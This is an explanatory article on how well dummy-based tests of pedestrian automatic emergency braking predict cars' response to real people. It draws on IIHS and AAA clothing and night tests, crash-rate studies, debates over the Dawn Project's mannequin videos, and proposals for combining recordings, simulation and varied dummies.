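A result on a dummy applies to people only if the detector responds to both in about the same way. Dummy makers match the outline, radar echo and leg movement to human measurements, which is a good reason to expect a similar response to people who are built and dressed like the dummy. For everyone else, an easy check is to change the dummy's appearance and see whether the result changes.

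### Changing the dummy's clothes

The best-known study of this kind comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. Each car approached a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h in the dark. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

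- black clothes
- black clothes with a reflective jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips that show how the limbs move
- white clothes

Light towers set the light level at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The cars used low beams for every combination of outfit and lighting. They were also tested with high beams when the dummy wore black and there was no street lighting.

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The Forester failed to stop completely in only one trial. If that trial accounts for the 2%, the Forester had between 40 and 66 trials, which means four or five for each of the 13 combinations.

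With low beams and no street lighting, the CX-5 slowed by an average of 30% for a dummy in plain black clothes. When reflective strips were added to the clothes, neither the CX-5 nor the CR-V slowed at all. The strips are supposed to help, since human drivers readily recognise their moving pattern as someone walking. IIHS announced the results in January 2025 in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

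Clothing doesn't explain all the collisions. With only low beams and no street lighting, the CR-V also failed to slow for the dummy in plain black, but it slowed by 40% with high beams. High beams increased the CX-5's speed reduction from 30% to 68%. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle to handle changes in a pedestrian's appearance at night. Their collision rates don't show which explanation is right. The strips may have overexposed the camera or broken up the outline, or the detectors may have had few figures wearing them in their training data.

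IIHS had already rated two of the three cars in its own night test. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the Forester had the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V the next one down, "advanced". The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester's good result held up when the clothes and lighting changed, but the CR-V's did not. A buyer therefore couldn't tell from the rating alone whether a car would cope with a reflective jacket, though two cars are too few to show how often ratings carry over to other clothes and lighting.

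AAA later tested four newer cars for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Engineers drove each car at 40 km/h towards a crossing adult dummy, by day and on an unlit track at night. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or an American road worker's fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which the car avoided the dummy.

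| | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore standard clothes and in 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes. These totals are similar, but the Accord gave no warning and didn't brake in any of its five night runs with the high-visibility clothes.

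Five runs per condition can't support firm conclusions about one car. The Accord avoided the dummy in two of its ten night runs, both with the dummy in standard rather than high-visibility clothes. If clothing made no difference, both successes would fall in the standard-clothes runs 22% of the time by chance. The Accord's three warnings, also all in standard clothes, are slightly stronger evidence, since that split would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The Accord's result is more believable because another Honda, the CR-V, also failed to respond to reflective strips. The Malibu's improvement could easily be due to chance.

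AAA also repeated its 2019 night test, in which earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 runs and never braked. In the repeat, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, which is real progress, at least for this dummy in its usual clothes.

Neither study used real people as pedestrians, so neither measures how often these cars would miss a road worker at night. They do show that a car can respond very differently when the dummy's clothes change but its body and movement stay the same. A detector this sensitive to a jacket may also be sensitive to other differences between the dummy and real people.

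### Crash rates on the road

Crash records involve real people, so their results don't have to be carried over from dummies. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes a study by Jessica Cicchino of nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes, which compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. In a subset of nearly 650 crashes with more detailed reports, the reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads at dawn, at dusk and at night. She found no reduction on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

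Researchers often don't know how far each car has travelled or how many pedestrians it has met. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, got round this with a second type of crash that pedestrian AEB shouldn't affect. They chose crashes in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car. If AEB did nothing for pedestrians, the ratio of equipped to unequipped cars should be the same in both types of crash. Their estimate of the reduction is

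$$E = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{AEB}} / A_{\text{no AEB}}}{B_{\text{AEB}} / B_{\text{no AEB}}}$$

where *A* counts cars that hit a pedestrian and *B* cars that another vehicle struck from behind. In Swedish data for 2012 to 2022 this gives

$$E = 1 - \frac{438/1690}{1361/4206} \approx 19.9\%$$

with a margin of 9.7 percentage points either way. For darkness the estimate was 16.9%, with a margin of 17.9, so there may have been no effect at all. An earlier study by the same three researchers, Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall's *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems*, found no reduction in darkness and one of 18% in daylight and twilight, which was not statistically significant. A summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation puts that study's overall figure at 8%.

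The largest American data set gives a lower estimate than IIHS's. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with crash reports from 16 states. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer frontal crashes that injured someone outside a motor vehicle. For fatal or serious injuries, the reduction was 10.0% (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 17.8%). The analysis found no difference by light condition, but PARTS warns that the sample may have been too small to detect one.

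| | Crashes | Overall reduction | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | pedestrians, US, 2017–2020 models | 27% | 32% | 33% on lit roads, none on unlit roads |
| Amin and colleagues | pedestrians, Sweden, 2012–2022 models | 19.9% | 20.3% | 16.9%, not significant |
| PARTS | pedestrians, cyclists and others, US, 2015–2023 models | 8.5% | no difference by light detected | no difference by light detected |

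The estimates differ partly because the studies count different crashes. PARTS includes cyclists and people on scooters, and a car that detects only pedestrians may do little for them. It also subtracts an adjustment because newer cars tend to crash less whatever equipment they have. All three studies found that pedestrian AEB prevents some crashes with real people, so the detectors can't be responding only to dummies.

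The reductions are much smaller than the success rates on test tracks. In daylight, AAA's four cars avoided the dummy in its standard clothes in 18 of 20 runs, or 90%. The reductions are also far smaller than studies have predicted. Amin and colleagues cite a prediction that pedestrian AEB would reduce the risk of death by 84 to 87%, and call for further research into the discrepancy.

Most of this gap could have causes other than the dummy. Many real crashes happen at speeds or in manoeuvres that the test runs don't cover, and IIHS found no benefit above 50 mph or in turns. Some drivers switch the function off, and the PARTS data show only whether the factory fitted it. Attentive drivers also prevent many of the easy crashes themselves, so on the road AEB can help only where the driver has failed, and those cases are probably harder. On the track, nobody brakes before the system does, so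 the results include stops that an ordinary driver would have made anyway.

The tests take place on dry tracks, but the Swedish data don't support bad weather as another explanation. Amin and colleagues found a larger reduction in rain, fog and snow (34%) than in good visibility (17%), although the margins of error overlap.

Suppose a car avoids 90% of collisions under test-like conditions, that 40% of real pedestrian crashes happen under such conditions, and that the function is on in 90% of them. If it prevents nothing elsewhere, it prevents

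$$0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \approx 32\%$$

of crashes, even if it responds to people exactly as it does to dummies. With these invented numbers, a reduction of about a third on the road is what a perfectly realistic dummy would lead us to expect. The gap therefore can't be used to measure how far people differ from dummies.

A better study would compare car models by their scores on dummies, to see whether those that score higher also hit fewer people. The three studies only compare cars with and without the function. The oldest also leaves out recent improvements. IIHS engineers note that the systems that did best in their night-time track tests were too new to appear in that study's crash data.

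Amin and colleagues found in the hospital records of 713 pedestrians that injuries were equally severe whether or not the car had AEB. They had expected AEB to make the collisions it didn't prevent less severe, because a car that brakes late still hits more slowly. They suggest that the systems either avoid a crash completely or don't brake at all, but in AAA's night runs the Malibu often braked and still hit the dummy. Alternatively, AEB may have turned some serious crashes into mild ones and prevented some mild ones altogether, leaving the mix of injuries unchanged. PARTS avoids this problem by comparing serious pedestrian crashes with a fixed set of control crashes.

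### Tuning to the test

A carmaker can improve its test results without improving its cars' response to people as much, most simply by training the detector on images of the dummy. *Zeus*, a paper by a student team, reports doing this with the team's adult-sized dummy. Carmakers could do the same, because they can buy the approved dummies. They seldom publish what their training data contain, so it is hard to establish how many production detectors have been trained on dummies.

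Training a detector on dummies can be legitimate. The car has to brake for the dummy, and a detector that has learned from a million people can also learn from a few thousand dummy images. But if developers also use the dummy to decide whether the detector is good enough, they may keep changes that help only with the dummy's black shirt, blue trousers and motorised hip. A team can do this unintentionally by running the official test every week and keeping whichever version does best.

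Tests influence what carmakers build. When IIHS made a good result in its pedestrian test a condition of its safety awards in 2019, only one in five vehicles it tested earned the highest rating. Two years later nearly half of the systems did, according to IIHS. But in the first night ratings, published in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), only four of 23 vehicles earned a superior rating. Carmakers had evidently worked on daylight performance because the ratings covered it. The crash data suggest that people benefited, but carmakers also give less attention to whatever the test leaves out, such as a reflective jacket.

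A more serious suspicion is that a car might recognise the test and perform better there than on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A braking system could recognise a test from an empty track, a perfectly steady speed, a platform under the dummy's feet, or the coordinates of a well-known test centre. There seems to be no documented case of a carmaker using such clues for pedestrian braking. The CR-V's and Accord's results are not such a case, because a detector trained on few images of reflective jackets would produce them without any deception.

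The official rules make this kind of tuning harder mainly by varying the test. Euro NCAP draws its cases at random and varies how the dummy moves, so software that had memorised one crossing would soon fail. A car that behaved differently on the road than in the test would also contradict the carmaker's declaration to Euro NCAP, and one that braked only for dummies would violate the American rule. A detector could still specialise in the dummy's appearance.

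Competition between makers adds a little variety to the test dummies. Euro NCAP approved another child dummy in June 2026 (Youd, 2026, *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target*). Dummies from different makers differ slightly in size and construction, so a detector that relied on a quirk of one might fail in a laboratory that uses another. But they all follow the same specification, so a detector tuned to that specification would pass with any of them.

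A rule against recognising the test would be worth having because it would deter deliberate fraud. It wouldn't help with a detector that has specialised in the test dummy by accident, because an inspector would find no instruction in the code. Changing the dummy's clothes without notice would expose both problems.

### When a car hits a mannequin in a demonstration

Critics of self-driving cars sometimes argue that a car that hits a mannequin would also hit a person. In the best-known example, the Dawn Project, an American campaign group, released advertisements on 9 August 2022 that showed Teslas striking child-sized mannequins. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla demands takedown of videos of cars mowing down child mannequins*, the group wanted Congress to ban Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. Carscoops reports that some critics regard the group's founder,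 Dan O'Dowd, as a competitor of Tesla because he also runs a company that makes operating systems for cars and aircraft.

Tesla's lawyer replied two days later in *Cease and Desist* (2022), a letter to O'Dowd. She states that the software recognises pedestrians, including children, and calls the tests misleading and probably fraudulent. She cites a report by the news site Electrek that FSD was not engaged at times in the videos. According to the newspaper article *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*, the Dawn Project then pointed to raw data indicating that FSD had been active, which cast doubt on parts of Electrek's report.

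To show that its cars protect children, Tesla cited IIHS tests in which a Model 3 and a Model Y avoided child dummies. Both sides therefore drew conclusions about children from human-shaped objects. Tesla's evidence is better in one respect, because an independent body ran a published test with a dummy designed for the purpose. But it doesn't show that FSD works, since the IIHS ratings concern automatic emergency braking, and a car can have good emergency braking and poor self-driving software.

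A Tesla supporter whom The Washington Times quotes asked how many runs had succeeded before the Dawn Project got one that failed. It is a fair question, and it doesn't depend on who is asking. If a car hits a mannequin in 10% of runs, a group that films 20 runs has an 88% chance of recording at least one collision:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A video of a single collision proves that the car can fail, but not how often it does. A manufacturer's video of a single successful stop likewise doesn't show how often the car stops.

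In November 2024, the host of the YouTube channel Dirty Tesla put objects on a dirt road and let FSD drive a Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, towards them at 20 to 30 mph. Kothari (2024), in *Tesla Cybertruck Driving On FSD Fails To Detect Mannequin*, reports that the truck ran over a ball, a small box and a bucket but stopped for a child's bicycle. When it approached a human-sized mannequin, the screen showed a faint, shapeless figure. The driver had to steer round the mannequin, and raising its arms didn't help.

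The word "fails" in that headline is stronger than the evidence from the screen supports. Something appeared on the display, so the software had probably registered an object, even if it hadn't classified it as a person. The display is also a simplified picture for the driver, and the planner may use objects that aren't shown on it. The host then stood in the road himself. The truck passed uncomfortably close to him in one run and stopped in the next. Two runs are also too few to estimate a rate, but they are evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the truck ignored the mannequin because its software had identified the figure as plastic.

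Internal logs would settle most of these disputes. A useful log records detected objects with their classes and confidence scores, predicted paths, brake commands, pedal positions, and whether the function was engaged.

| What happened | What the logs would contain | What follows for people |
|---|---|---|
| the detector missed the mannequin | no object in that position, or only one with a very low score | people who look similar may be in danger |
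| the detector found it but the car didn't brake | a tracked pedestrian, but no brake command or a late one | the car may also fail to brake for people |
| the detector classified it as something else | an object with another class or none | little about people, unless people get the same class |
| the function was off, or the driver overrode it | a record of the mode and pedal positions | nothing about the detector |

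If the detector correctly classified the mannequin as an object, the collision still counts against the car, but as a failure to brake for an obstacle.

In AAA's daytime runs with the dummy in standard clothes, the Tesla Model 3 detected the dummy and warned the driver every time, when the dummy was still about 24 to 27 metres away. However, it never applied the emergency brake, and it hit the dummy twice at about 26 km/h. Without the warning data, a video of those collisions would make it look as if the car had not detected the dummy. AAA explains that regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver releases the accelerator, was sufficient. This can't be the full explanation, since the car still hit the dummy in two runs.

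Makers have the logs and could publish them. Demonstrators could film every run, show the pedals and the screen, and state in advance how many runs they will make. They could also repeat the approach with a volunteer standing at the same spot in the same clothes, as long as a safety driver stops the car 30 metres short. If the detector reports the volunteer at 40 metres with high confidence but doesn't report the mannequin, the collision with the mannequin is poor evidence about people. If it reports neither, that result supports the critics much more strongly than any video of a broken mannequin.

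### Combining several kinds of test

The most direct improvement is to vary the dummies. If a laboratory divides 60 runs among 20 different figures, three runs each, the effective sample size at *ρ* = 0.5 rises from about two to 30. If it draws the figures at random from a list of common outfits and body shapes, it can also estimate a failure rate for the whole list. Comparing two particular outfits requires 35 to 40 runs with each for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 95% to 70%, compared with the five that AAA made.

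Recordings of real people can cover thousands of individuals, including kinds of people no dummy represents. Engineers replay the recordings through the detector and count how many people it misses in each group, such as children, wheelchair users or people in dark coats. A recording can't show whether the car would have stopped in time, because the images stay the same even if the software decides to brake. A carmaker that selects its own clips can leave out those its detector handles badly, so an independent body should draw them at random. People should label the clips without seeing the detector's output, because otherwise they may overlook the same pedestrians it missed.

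Simulation can cover cases that are too dangerous or too rare to stage, such as a toddler running out in heavy rain. But a simulated toddler is also just a human-shaped object, and a project may use only a few such figures, as SMIRK did with eight. Simulations also tend to overestimate safety benefits. A review, *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, found that AEB prevented 40 to 72% of the relevant crashes in simulations and 27 to 46% in crash statistics, mostly for collisions between vehicles. The review attributes the difference to idealised conditions. Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real track runs in it, including runs that failed. If the simulated car stops where the real one didn't, there is little reason to trust the simulator's results for a toddler in the rain.

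All these methods are more useful when engineers record the detector's output as well as whether the car hits something. Distances and times show the safety margin shrinking before collisions start. In AAA's runs in standard clothes, the Accord warned at 17 to 18 metres by day and, when it warned at all, at 7 to 11 metres by night. In one night run it began to brake just 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 6.3 metres even at a steady 1 g, so no brake could have prevented the collision by then, and the fault lay in late detection or a late decision. A simple count of collisions also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a stop with room to spare. In four of the daytime runs with high-visibility clothes, the Tesla stopped 4 to 10 centimetres from the dummy, while the Malibu never came closer than two metres.

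Separate records for detection and braking also make it possible to combine evidence from people with evidence from dummies. If the driver does nothing and the car can't avoid a person it hasn't detected in time, then

$$P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{person}) = P(\text{detect in time} \mid \text{person}) \times P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{detected in time})$$

Engineers can measure the first factor from recordings of real people and the second from runs with a dummy. The dummy is a good substitute in those runs because once the software has identified a pedestrian and its path, what the pedestrian is made of has little effect on braking. This assumes that people move roughly as predictably as the dummy does, and that the software doesn't brake later or less hard for figures with lower confidence scores. Engineers can check the second assumption in the logs.

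Suppose a detector finds 97% of recorded pedestrians in time, and the car avoids the dummy in all 60 runs in which it detects it in time. The car's chance of avoiding a pedestrian it has detected in time is then at least 95%, so it should avoid at least about 92% of all pedestrians under those conditions. If the same detector finds only 80% of wheelchair users in time, that minimum drops to about 76% for them, and further runs with a standing dummy could raise it to 80% at most.
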